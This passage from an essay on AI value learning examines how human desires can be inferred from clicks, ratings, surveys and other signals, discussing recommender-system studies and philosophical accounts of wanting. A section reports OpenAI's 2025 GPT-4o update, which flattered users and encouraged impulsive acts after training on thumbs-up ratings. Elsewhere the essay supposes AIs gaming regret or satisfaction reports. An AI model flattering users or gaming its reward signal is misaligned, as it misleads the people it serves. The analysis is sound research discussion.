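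The proposal has not yet been tested in experiments. Lang and Forré call the imitation of the rater its most speculative part, because a prompt that changes what a model writes may not change how it represents things internally. An early copy is less capable than the final model, but there is no particular reason to expect it to overlook the same things as a person.

Their main analysis also assumes that raters can state their evaluations as exact numbers. Suppose Alice enjoys the fourth story as much as before but rates it 3 instead of 4 because, like many people, she compresses her ratings near the top of a scale. The only values that now fit are −3 for rule-breaking, 1 for non-linear telling, and 0 for both scariness and moral lessons. That one-point change alters all four values, and the AI would conclude that she doesn't care whether a story is scary, even with exact knowledge of what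 she believed about every story.

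## Which other data can correct what people say and do?

Steiner proposed correcting distorted survey answers with a human model that learns about the distortion from other data. These data could include clicks, purchases, second thoughts, a friend's opinion or a brain scan. None of them shows a desire directly, so the model needs a separate account of how the desire produced each one.

The ticket buyer's purchases told the AI only that her desire $d$ and the error in her beliefs $b$ add up to 0.4. Suppose she also says, when asked, that a ticket is worth −0.7 to her. Her answer contains a reporting error $e$, so

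$$d + b = 0.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad d + e = -0.7$$

The AI had one equation with two unknowns and now has two equations with three unknowns. The two figures differ by 1.1, so it knows that at least one of them is wrong, which it could not tell from her purchases alone. But her desire could still be −1, if her answer is slightly too high, or 0.4, if her answer is far too low because she is ashamed of gambling. Averaging the two figures assumes that their errors cancel.

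A second source can therefore reveal an error without correcting it. To correct it, the AI also has to know something about the error, for example that it is zero in certain cases or grows when people are tired. Recommender systems, which choose posts, films or products for each user, are a good place to look for such knowledge, because platforms record what millions of people click on and can ask some of them what they wanted to see.

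### Two selves and one feed

A party guest who has emptied a bowl of chips may hope the host will take the bowl away, but a host who judges by what she eats will refill it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that makes the same mistake. They assume that the platform aims only to benefit its users, so any harm comes from its model of them.

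Each user in their model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each post has a probability $p$ of appealing to the impulsive self, which then moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gains $v$ on average from each post until it has had enough, and after each post it still wants more with probability $q$. With every post, the user also gives up $W$, the value of whatever they could have been doing instead. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and it foresees what the impulsive self will do.

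The reflective self gets $1/(1-q)$ posts on average before it has had enough, and the impulsive self then keeps the user there for another $p/(1-p)$ posts. If the user opens the app, the expected session length and benefit are therefore

$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Raising either $p$ or $q$ makes sessions longer, but raising $p$ lowers the benefit. The table starts from a user with $v = 1.5$, $W = 1$, $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0$.

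| Change to the posts | Average session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 posts | 5 |
| They hold her interest for longer ($q = 0.929$) | 14 posts | 7 |
| They are harder to stop reading ($p = 0.8$) | 14 posts | 1 |
| They are harder still to stop reading ($p = 0.833$) | 15 posts | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can't tell the second row from the third. If it keeps raising $p$, sessions lengthen until she would rather stay away, and then she abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only $p$ varies, sessions are longest at the value where her benefit is zero.

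But more tempting posts may also be better for her. Suppose $v$ is $1.5 + p$. Her benefit then rises with session length at first and peaks at about 9.7, when she reads 12 posts. A platform that maximises session length would keep her reading until about 24 posts, when her benefit has fallen back to zero.

Other behaviour could help distinguish these cases. She has better things to do on some evenings, so $W$ varies. With the original posts, or with posts that hold her interest for longer, she opens the app whenever $W$ is below 1.5. With $p = 0.8$, she opens it only when $W$ is below about 1.07. So if her sessions get longer while her visits become rarer, the posts have probably become harder to stop reading. This inference assumes, as the model does, that opening the app is always a considered decision, which is doubtful for anyone who reaches for their phone out of habit.

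### What lies behind the click

Some people buy only small bags of Doritos because they eat whatever is in the house. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg et al. (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that restocks itself according to what such a person eats. It never runs out of milk, but it replaces the small bags with large ones, and then orders more of those. They call this an inversion problem because the goal depends on a mental state that the data don't record, so the designer has to work backwards from behaviour to that state.

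They compare the problem to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long echoes take to return, but the crew can convert this time into a distance only if they know how fast sound travels in water of that temperature, pressure and salinity. Recording more echoes doesn't provide that knowledge, just as recording more meals doesn't provide a theory of why people snack.

The same problem arises when a program learns from experts. Programs that read X-rays usually learn to predict what a radiologist would say, although their designers want the radiologist's best judgement. Radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. As far as Kleinberg and Mullainathan know, nobody who automates medical judgements allows for this, and the data typically don't include how long the doctor had been working.

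Data on working hours can correct errors in a radiologist's readings, because her hours affect how many mistakes she makes but not what she knows. If she reads similar X-rays differently at nine in the morning and at six in the evening, fatigue probably explains the difference. The comparison won't reveal mistakes she makes just as often when she is fresh.

Search engines have already benefited from a correction like this. People tend to click on results near the top of the page even when a lower one would suit them better. A result's position affects whether people notice it, but not what they are looking for. Eye-tracking studies measured this effect, and engineers used the measurements to improve the rankings. To do this, they needed only a good account of one step between wanting a page and clicking on it, not a complete model of the searcher's mind.

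Some behaviour is also more deliberate than the rest. In an audit that Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe, Agan and colleagues (2022) found that Facebook's feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower in the United States, and posts by friends of another religion lower in India. Users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. The researchers didn't find the same bias in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which people consider more carefully, and in a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. This is good evidence that hasty clicking produced at least part of the bias in the feed.

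One could give more weight to deliberate actions such as commenting, but these may still be biased. Suppose hasty clicks favour a user's own group by 8 points and more careful ones by 4. If each further step in care reduces the bias by another 4 points, it is zero at the next step. If each step halves the bias, 2 points remain. To tell whether the user has a considered preference for her own group, we would therefore need to know how the bias changes beyond the range of the data. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept this and conclude that psychologists need to provide mathematical models, because most psychological theories predict only the direction of an effect.

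They also suggest surveying a small sample of users and applying the results to similar people. If 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and 18-year-old athletes don't mind, the pantry can treat the two groups differently without asking each customer. This is sensible, but it uses surveys to correct behavioural data, whereas Steiner wanted other data to correct surveys. Both can be right, since people may answer a survey free of temptation and still use the rating scale badly, but an AI can't assume that either source is always right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan define a preference as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. They add that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, whatever those may be.

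### Trusting one button

Surveys are expensive, so Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used a single trusted signal instead, which they call an anchor. They treated value as a hidden variable that is either present or absent each time Twitter notifies someone about a tweet. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

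An example with invented figures shows how the anchor makes other behaviour informative. Suppose users value half of their notifications and press the button on 2% of the total. If they never press it on the ones they value, they must press it on 4% of the ones they don't. Suppose also that they press it on only 0.4% of the notifications whose tweets they reply to. If replying doesn't change how readily people press the button on something they don't value, then users didn't value 0.4/4, or 10%, of these notifications. A notification whose tweet gets a reply therefore has a 90% probability of being valued.

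The condition about replying matters because a similar condition fails for clicking. People often click on a notification to find out what it is about and only then decide that they want fewer like it. Suppose they press the button on 3% of the notifications they have clicked on. The calculation above would give an estimate that 75% of the clicked notifications were unwanted. But if people press the button on 8% of the unwanted notifications they have clicked on, because they now know what those notifications were about, then only 3/8, or about 38%, were unwanted.

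Milli and colleagues met this problem when they fitted their model to three days of data from millions of users. The table gives their estimates of the probability that a user valued a notification, given one thing the user did. They set this probability at 50% before taking any behaviour into account.

| What the user did | Ignoring that clicking or opening leads to use of the button | Allowing for it |
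|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 44% | 69% |
| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 6 seconds | 26% | 80% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |

Whether watching a video is evidence for or against value therefore depends on one assumption about why people press a button. The researchers had independent grounds for the change, since users were more likely to press the button after clicking or opening. But they also judged the model by whether its results matched what they expected, so their view of what clicks mean influenced the choice. They needed other rough assumptions, including that users value none of the notifications sent at random and half of those chosen by an algorithm.

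If the anchor is wrong, the error spreads to everything the AI infers from it. Suppose users value every notification about layoffs at their company but find the news so unpleasant that they press the button on 3% of these notifications. With the 4% figure from before, the method would conclude that they value only a quarter of them. The designer might not notice this error, because a quarter is a plausible figure. If users pressed the button on 6%, the estimate would be −50%, which the designer would recognise as impossible.

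Milli and colleagues reject the "Favorite" button as an anchor because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation politely. They recommend interviewing users about why they press each button, and checking the estimated value against what people say in surveys. An anchor replaces many vague assumptions about clicks, replies and viewing time with one assumption that researchers can investigate. It also partly defines what "value" means in the model, so two designers with different anchors may be measuring different things.

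### Letting answers choose the posts

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues examined how a Twitter feed might change if the platform showed people what they say they want instead of relying on clicks. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for instance by replying or lingering.

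The users then read all the tweets in random order. For each one, they reported the emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table compares their reports on the algorithm's selection with their reports on the most recent tweets, in standard deviations, a measure of how much the reports normally varied.

| What users reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
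|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's tweets also expressed more hostility towards political opponents (+0.24) and made readers feel worse about those opponents (−0.17). They made readers slightly happier (+0.12). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with this algorithm than with the most recent tweets. By that measure users preferred the algorithm, but they said they liked its political tweets less.

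The researchers then took the roughly 20 tweets each user had seen and picked the ten that the user most wanted more of, breaking ties at random. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, and they made readers happier. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the two selections.

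An AI that took these answers at face value would conclude that people want to see their opponents insulted and would rather not hear from them, and it may be right. On Facebook, people's answers had removed a bias between racial and religious groups, but on Twitter they seemed to strengthen a political one. Milli and colleagues suggest that political bias may be partly deliberate, in which case asking people to reflect won't get rid of it. They also tried breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets. This greatly reduced the hostility without showing users more of their own side, but the preference for civility came from the researchers.

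Nobody used the new selection as a feed, so the study can't show how people would respond to it over time. The selection was made from only about 20 tweets, half of which the algorithm had selected for engagement, so the pool may have included few polite tweets from the other side for users to approve of. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

What people say can partly match what they do, such as which accounts they follow, so this is not simply a conflict between words and deeds. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They asked each user which of 19 basic values, such as tradition or caring, mattered to them, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. A user's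 stated values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that the algorithm promoted among those posts.

What people liked or reposted correlated with their stated values (0.22 to 0.41), but what they replied to hardly did (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), presumably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but according to code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A designer who treats an angry reply as a sign that the person wants more such posts has the wrong response model. Epstein and colleagues caution that only a further experiment could establish whether replies cause the mismatch, and they recorded only 961 acts of engagement whose values they could label.

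### When the ratings reward flattery

Clicking a thumbs-up takes more thought than lingering on a post, and it expresses an opinion, so it might seem a safer guide to what people want. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

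OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so the case is only suggestive evidence about ratings.

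A rating error is more dangerous in training than in a survey. Suppose a frank answer is worth 2 to a user, who rates it accurately. A flattering answer is worth 1, but the flattery adds 1.5 to its rating. The ratings are 2 and 2.5, so training favours the flattering answer. If flattering answers are rare, this error barely changes a survey's estimate of average answer quality. But a system trained to maximise ratings will produce more and more flattering answers, because it is rewarded for the error as much as for the value.

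OpenAI had two other, conflicting sources of evidence before the release. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though nobody had asked them to look for flattery and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. The testers, who were judging the model against the company's own guidelines, did better here than the users. But a company that always preferred its staff's judgement would be training the model on what its staff want.

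In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Waiting lets people find out whether the advice was good. However, many other things also affect how satisfied someone is after several months, and a person who has come to depend on praise may be very satisfied with an assistant that praises them.

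### Hindsight, regret, other people and the body

Long-term satisfaction is one of several sources of data that might correct both clicks and quick ratings. Each source avoids a particular error, but interpreting it requires a further assumption.

| Source | Error it can avoid | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Choices after correct information | False beliefs | The information changes the desire, or fails to remove temptation |
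| Judgements in hindsight | Wrong forecasts of what an experience will be like | Luck counts as good or bad judgement |
| Regret | Temptation at the moment of choice | Later costs feel larger than past pleasure |
| Judgements by other people | The person's own vanity or craving | The judges' interests, standards and prejudices |
| Bodily and brain measures | Dishonest or clumsy reporting | A wrong link between the signal and the desire |

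Giving people correct information helps when their beliefs are mistaken, although teaching the ticket buyer the odds may also have spoiled her daydream. It helps much less with the owner of the smart pantry, who already knows how a large bag of Doritos will affect her.

Hindsight works well for a film or a tweet, because the viewer has by then had the whole experience, but it works badly for a lottery. If the chance of winning is one in ten million, a survey of 1,000 buyers after the draw has one chance in 10,000 of including a winner. Nearly everybody will wish they had kept their money, even if the prize was large enough to make the ticket a good buy. Such a survey measures how people feel about losing. The AI would have to learn the value of winning from another source and combine the two, weighted by the true odds.

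Regret has a similar problem even when luck plays no part. The donut was worth 10 to Alice when she ate it and −8 one step later. If somebody asks her at that later step, she feels only the −8 and regrets the donut, though it was worth +2 over both steps (still less than the cafe). She now undervalues the donut, after her craving made her overvalue it. An AI could ask her at both times, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give each answer.

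Other people can see a habit that someone can't or won't admit, but they can also be worse judges than the person herself. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite research by Pierson and colleagues (2021) on knee pain, in which clinicians were more likely to overlook physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients. A program trained on the clinicians' opinions would miss those problems too. In this case, the patients' own reports of pain could correct the clinicians' opinions.

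Bodily measures don't require anyone to choose a number, but researchers usually learn what the signals mean by comparing them with people's choices or answers. If a program learned to predict ratings from brain scans of the woman whose rating scale was logarithmic, it would reproduce her distorted scale however good the scanner was. Some signals are also ambiguous. The Twitter algorithm's selection made readers both angrier and happier, and a sensor that detected only excitement would record either change as an increase.

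Eye tracking succeeded in web search because researchers used it only to find out which results people had looked at, and used clicks to infer what people wanted. Brain and body measures are similarly most convincing as evidence about one step of the human model, such as whether the ticket buyer noticed the odds printed on the back of the ticket. If she never looked at them, her purchase is not evidence that she knew the odds and bought the ticket anyway.

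## What decides which part of the model counts as the desire?

An AI with every kind of data about the ticket buyer would still have to decide whether the lesson about the odds, which ended her daydreaming, corrected a mistake or took away something she wanted. Another survey or brain scan wouldn't settle this, because the AI would already have the facts about what happened, and the remaining question is how to classify them.

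The classification might come from people's shared judgements about each other, from an assumption that the designers state openly, or from the way the ticket buyer herself pictures the world. Some economists doubt that anything inside her corresponds to the desire.

### Explaining people as people do

Dennett's intentional stance is a method of prediction in which you assume that someone is rational, work out what she ought to believe given what she has seen and what she ought to want given her needs, and predict that she will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict people from physics alone. A woman takes a phone call from her husband, who is bringing his boss home for dinner and will buy wine on the way. Anyone who overhears the call can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian could make the same prediction only by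 tracking an enormous number of particles, and would find the eavesdropper's success miraculous.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett explains what makes such talk true. On his account, data contain a real pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every item. Listing a picture of 900 black or white dots, for example, takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular bars apart from nine strays, you can state the rule for the bars and give the strays' positions, at about 10 bits each. If a quarter of the dots are strays, the best code still needs only about 730 bits. If half are strays, no code saves anything and there is no pattern. For Dennett, beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in people's behaviour. Anyone who ignores them loses predictive power, but they needn't correspond to any particular object in the brain.

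So the desire is whatever plays that role when we explain people in the usual way. We can't identify it just by looking for a short explanation, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the reversed explanation of the man's seat belt, on which he hates safety and is bad at avoiding it, is almost as short as the everyday one. Dennett's method rules out the reversed explanation by assuming that people are mostly rational and want roughly what creatures like them need. But it gives little guidance about the short trips, where somebody has to judge whether the man wants something unusual or has made a mistake.

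These judgements aren't stable. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people assess even their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and don't notice some of their own biases.

Dennett thinks two ways of ascribing beliefs to a person could differ substantially, and even make different predictions, without any deeper fact that makes one of them correct. A commenter in a later online discussion of human values compared this to approximating π by a fraction. We can use 3, 22/7 or 355/113, depending on how much precision we need, but no fraction equals π exactly. Choosing a model of a person in this way seems right for helping a friend with her shopping, but it is less comfortable for an AI that will act on its choice millions of times.

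Some philosophers think the facts about desires are more definite than that. Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, holds that the correct interpretation of a person is the one that best rationalises how she is disposed to act, given her evidence. He shows that this can leave a lot undetermined if choices are the only data. Suppose an AI is planning an outing for two friends, one of whom would rather run and the other walk. It needs to know whose preference is stronger. But multiplying all of one friend's utilities by ten, or adding the same amount to each, leaves her choices exactly as rational as before.

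Williams describes two men who make the same choice in every situation. One dislikes almost everything and picks the least bad option, while the other chooses among things that delight him. To tell them apart, Williams adds felt pleasure and displeasure to the facts an interpretation must fit.

If shared judgement decides what counts as the desire, a human model should have the steps that people use to explain each other's behaviour, usually including belief and some allowance for lapses. The number of steps may vary by case, since people don't mention planning depth when they explain why a friend scratched his nose. The data should then include people's explanations of behaviour as well as the behaviour. The ratings 120 people gave to explanations of Alice's walk past the donut shop are data of this kind.

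### Where would the training signal come from?

Steiner used to think that the right human model, trained to predict behaviour, would learn human values automatically. He came to suspect that no such model exists, because any model flexible enough to represent human values is also flexible enough to predict people without modelling them the way people model each other. Designers may therefore have to train the AI explicitly to model people that way.

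Steiner considers whether ordinary machine learning already has a remedy. A neural network usually has far more adjustable parameters than its task requires, so many different settings fit the training data, including some that merely memorise it. Networks still often do well on new cases, and engineers encourage this by stopping the training early or by penalising, for instance, large parameters. If the intentional stance is in some sense the obvious way to model people, a penalty might push a network towards it. He thinks this is worth trying, but sees no chance that the standard penalties will be enough, because the concepts people use for each other are so messy.

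A suitable penalty would have to measure how human the AI's way of explaining people is. Such a measure is too complicated to write by hand, so the designers would probably have to train a second network on explanations that people had rated. But the second network could learn to predict the ratings without understanding the explanations as the raters do, and then it would need a penalty of its own. Steiner asks how to end this regress but doesn't have an answer.

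Steiner had met a version of the problem before. *How to get value learning and reference wrong* (2019) describes his failed attempts to have an AI learn a concept from examples. You could get an ancient Roman to sort horses from other things with some gestures and broken Latin. Teaching him to recognise potassium-40 would take far longer, although a horse is physically much more complicated. The Roman's brain has, in effect, a short code for horses and a long one for potassium-40. Steiner wanted an AI with similarly short codes for whatever people find obvious.

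Favouring rules with short codes only delays the problem of the koala labels, because the rule that fits the examples best is still "whatever people would give as an example". Suppose the code for "strawberry" is 30 bits shorter than the code for "what the labellers call a strawberry", which makes the first rule about a billion times more likely at the start. Realistic plastic fruit fools the labellers in 2% of the pictures. The second rule predicts these errors, so it gains about 0.14 bits per picture and makes up the 30 bits after a little over 200 pictures.

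The AI could instead treat the labellers as cooperating with it, and try to learn what they are pointing at. If they leave out the plastic strawberries they recognise, they are indicating that plastic strawberries don't count, even ones that would fool them. But the AI then has to know that the people are doing the pointing, rather than the whole process that turns pictures into labels. To tell it that, the designers have to point at the people, and understanding what is being pointed at is the ability they were trying to give the AI.

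The regress may be less daunting than it looks, because people face it too. A child needs only a limited number of corrections to learn to explain what others want, presumably because her brain is similar to theirs. Large language models start with a lot of text in which people explain each other's behaviour in terms of wants and beliefs, so they may need less correction than Steiner feared. Whether that is enough depends on how reliably anyone can extract a model's representation of people's desires.

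### Stating the assumption

Armstrong prefers to add the missing information explicitly. He calls an assumption normative if it distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy. No observation can favour either pair, so the assumption helps define the person's reward function rather than discover it. He and Mindermann connect this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

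His main example is regret, in the everyday sense. In *Normative assumptions*, somebody has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. He says he is happy if he gets the sword and unhappy if he gets the phone. It seems obvious that he prefers the sword, but an AI that treats speech as just another kind of behaviour can't conclude this. Write $\alpha$ for how much more he values the sword than the phone, and $\beta$ for how much he values saying "happy" over saying "unhappy". Add $\gamma$ to the second figure if he got the sword and $\delta$ if he got the phone. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the Boltzmann formula.) If he is rational, his two remarks imply that

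$$\beta + \gamma \ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta + \delta \le 0$$

The value of the sword, $\alpha$, appears in neither condition. He had no control over which gift he got, and perhaps he just likes saying those words on those occasions. If the designers add the assumption that expressions of regret are truthful, the AI can conclude that $\alpha$ is not negative.

The man could still be perfectly anti-rational, meaning that he wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but fails to. To exclude this, Armstrong lets him influence which gift he gets. If he repeatedly tries to get the sword and is pleased when he succeeds, the simplest explanation is that he is rational in both his actions and his speech. Simplicity wasn't enough on its own to choose between explanations, but it helps once the regret assumption is in place.

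The assumption can also work as an extra step in Bayesian updating. When the man without a seat belt says he regrets leaving it off on a short trip, the everyday explanation and the greedy one predicted the remark equally well, so their odds don't change. The designers might still tell the AI to multiply the odds of the everyday explanation by nine. If the two were equally likely before, the everyday explanation now has a probability of 90%, even though no observation favoured it.

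Armstrong asks whether the regret assumption is correct and answers, "kinda?". Someone who wanted a sword will not say so if a beloved but formal relative has just given him a phone. A commenter imagined a person who regrets all his choices, from whose regrets the AI could learn nothing. If the designers add enough exceptions to cover such cases, the assumption becomes so complicated that simplicity no longer helps.

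Researchers could ask people which of their regrets are genuine, but they would have to assume that the answers are correct. They could look for signs of genuine regret in the brain, but someone would first have to choose the genuine examples. Armstrong also warns that regret needs to be balanced against other assumptions, since an AI that relied on it alone might try to minimise regret by giving people easy lives or making them complacent.

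Another commenter objected that Armstrong assumes there are no independent facts about what is good for someone. If there are such facts, a normative assumption can be false and not merely unattractive. This matters less in practice, because observation alone wouldn't reveal the facts and the designers would still have to assume something. The approach's main advantage is that designers can't hide what they assumed. Milli and colleagues, for example, openly assumed that nobody presses "See less often" on a notification they value, and readers can reject that assumption.

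This approach limits how many steps a human model can usefully have. The AI could attribute part of the ticket buyer's 0.4 to each new source of error, so the designers need an assumption or a comparison that distinguishes that error from the desire. The most useful data are those that someone is willing to defend an assumption about.

### Learning what "wanting" means from examples

A commenter discussing the theorem with Armstrong suggested doing without a reward function. In the example, it is your first day at a factory, and you follow Alice as she looks after the Big Machine. "Looks like it's flooping again," she says, and whacks it. After you have seen this many times, you know roughly what flooping is. A flooping machine usually makes a certain noise, usually has a loose belt, and usually has a gear out of place. In borderline cases, neither you nor Alice could say whether it is flooping.

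The AI would learn about motivation in the same way. It would first build a model that predicts people, with no parts labelled. People would then give it examples of someone wanting to take a walk, braid their hair or be accepted by their friends, until it formed a loose category of human motivation. The more examples the AI has, the less it matters how it is inclined to generalise. With astronomically many, it could look up each case instead of generalising.

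The commenter argued that people aren't agents pursuing a reward function, so it is unsurprising that there is no best way to model them as such. This is a fair response to the theorem, because an AI can learn a fuzzy category without dividing the whole policy into a planner and a reward. But Armstrong's larger point still holds, since each label the AI learns from is itself a normative assumption about a single case.

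The labels also have the problem of the plastic strawberries, and labellers will agree most readily about cases where nobody needed help. If half of them call the daydream a desire and half call it a symptom of error, the AI learns that the case is borderline. That may be exactly right as an account of the word "want", but the AI still has to decide whether to buy the ticket.

Mistakes about wanting can also be harder to detect than mistakes about flooping. If you misunderstand flooping, you whack the machine and see that it is still broken. An AI that misunderstands wanting might make people report that they are satisfied, and there would be nothing like the machine to check those reports against.

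On this approach, the number of steps in the predictor hardly matters, because the labels identify the desire wherever the network represents it. The labels therefore have to distinguish desire from behaviour. They should cover many situations in which people fail to do what they want, or do what they don't want, because a category learned only from successful action could turn out to mean "what people do".

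### Caring about things that may not exist

All these methods let somebody other than the ticket buyer decide what counts as her desire. John Wentworth begins with what her desires are about. In *The Pointers Problem*, he imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. One world contains a genocide in an obscure country, but she doesn't notice it in the pictures, so she ranks that world as high as the others. If a few of the pictures show news reports about mass graves, she ranks those worlds low, and the AI may conclude that she wants mass killings kept out of the news.

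She wants the killings not to happen, whether or not she hears of them. Her desires depend on what Wentworth calls latent variables, which are things in her picture of the world that she can only infer from what she sees and hears. Most of what people care about is like this, such as the happiness behind a smile. She may also care about strangers she will never meet or think of. No choice of hers affects them, so her choices can't show how much she cares.

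The AI needs to know what in the real world, or in its own model, corresponds to the variables in the ticket buyer's picture of the world. This is the pointers problem. Suppose she always plays her late mother's numbers because she believes it makes her mother happy. Her desire depends on her mother's present happiness, a variable that the AI's model may not contain. If it doesn't, the thing she cares about is undefined in that model, but the AI will make bad predictions if it adopts her picture of the world instead.

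It could instead describe its possible actions and ask her to rank them, but she can't foresee all their consequences, and her picture of the world isn't accurate. Some actions may not fit into that picture at all, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a medieval farmer's.

There is hope of solving the problem for some variables. For example, trees form a recurring pattern, and an alien with a very different picture of the world could notice that examining one tree tells you something about the next. Wentworth has no general method for finding such correspondences or for recognising when none exists. In 2020, he considered this the main conceptual obstacle to aligning AI.

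A commenter objected that the problem assumes people have one true set of values defined over one model of the world, when we can describe a person at many levels and each suggests different goals. Wentworth answered with the example of a robot into which he has programmed a utility function. We can also describe the robot as atoms, circuits or code, and each description might suggest different goals, but it is still clear which utility function he programmed. This reply works for the robot because somebody put the function there. Since nobody did that for the ticket buyer, it remains in dispute whether the buyer has one particular set of values to refer to.

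For human models, this makes the belief step much larger. In the kiosk calculation, belief was a single number, the 1.4 she added to the value of a ticket. That assumed she and the AI had the same ticket in mind and differed only about the odds. If they divide the world up differently, the model also needs to represent her concepts and translate them into the AI's. Rankings of pictures won't provide this, so it would be more useful to learn how she distinguishes things that look alike, and what she does when she finds out one of her concepts was confused.

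### Finding out what you want

Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that people handle such discoveries about themselves by revising beliefs about their own values, much as they revise other beliefs. Someone who says "I thought I wanted that, but when I tried it, it was pretty meh" sounds like they are correcting a belief. In their account, the evidence for these beliefs comes from the brain's reward signals, such as pleasure and disgust, so reward and value are different things.

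In their example, a man eats escamoles for the first time and enjoys them, then feels disgusted when he learns that they are ant larvae. Later he reflects that he has a built-in aversion to insects, which would have caused the disgust whatever he valued, so he partly regains his good opinion of the dish.

In an example with invented numbers, before the disgust he thinks there is a 20% chance that eating larvae really goes against his values and, independently, a 50% chance that he has a built-in aversion. Either would cause disgust, so the probability of disgust is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Once he feels it, the chance that eating larvae goes against his values rises to 0.2/0.6, or one in three. If he then becomes certain of the built-in aversion, the chance falls back to 20%, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

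Critics replied that he had learned about escamoles, not about his values. Liking them now may not mean that he always liked them. Similarly, a teenager who gives up an ideal may have changed her values rather than discovered that she never valued it. Wentworth and Lorell accept that values can change, but stress that people reason as though they had fixed values to learn about, which doesn't prove that they have any. Wentworth compares values to a computer-generated apple on a television. There is no real apple, yet you can predict that the spot on its side will still be there in a minute, and if half the screen goes blue, you blame the television rather than the apple.

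It can be unclear whether something has interfered with a person's reward signal or the signal reflects what she values. Suppose singing stops giving someone any pleasure while she is ill. She might say that the illness interfered with the signal, or that she values singing only when she is well. Similarly, one person would refuse to enter a machine that gave him a wonderful illusory life, while another would gladly enter it. A critic argued that no evidence could show which of them had misread his own reward signals.

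Wentworth accepts that some uncertainty might remain whatever we observe, and regards this as normal. Even if you knew the speed of every particle in a gas, he says, the standard model would leave you slightly unsure of its temperature. But the comparison makes the theory of values look better than it is, because the uncertainty about temperature shrinks as the number of particles grows. It is below 1% with 10,000 particles and below 0.1% with a million. Ten thousand more days of observation at the kiosk would not help us tell how much of the ticket buyer's 0.4 is desire and how much is error. Wentworth says that where two people draw different conclusions from similar rewards, they must have started from different assumptions. That may well be true, but then their conclusions depend mostly on those assumptions.

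If this account is right, people act on what they believe they want, and they form that belief from felt rewards, some of which have causes other than the desire itself. The usual chain of steps leaves out this self-knowledge, so a model would need a step for it near the beginning. The best data would be histories of people changing their minds about what they want, including which feelings they dismissed and why. An AI that took the ticket buyer's present opinion as final would ignore the possibility that she is still learning what she wants.

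### A rational person inside the biased one

Behavioural economists must also separate desire from error when they advise governments. Many treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if nothing had distorted her reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this assumes a rational agent that knows what it wants but is trapped inside a psychological shell that interferes with its choices. Psychologists can describe how the shell works, but economists assume the agent is rational without explaining its psychology.

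In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had been given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups would leave with either the mug or the money, so the difference looks irrational, but it doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another experiment, workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. They chose unhealthy snacks more often in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. The time of day when they chose is a poor reason to want an unhealthy snack the following week, but that doesn't mean a healthy one is the right choice.

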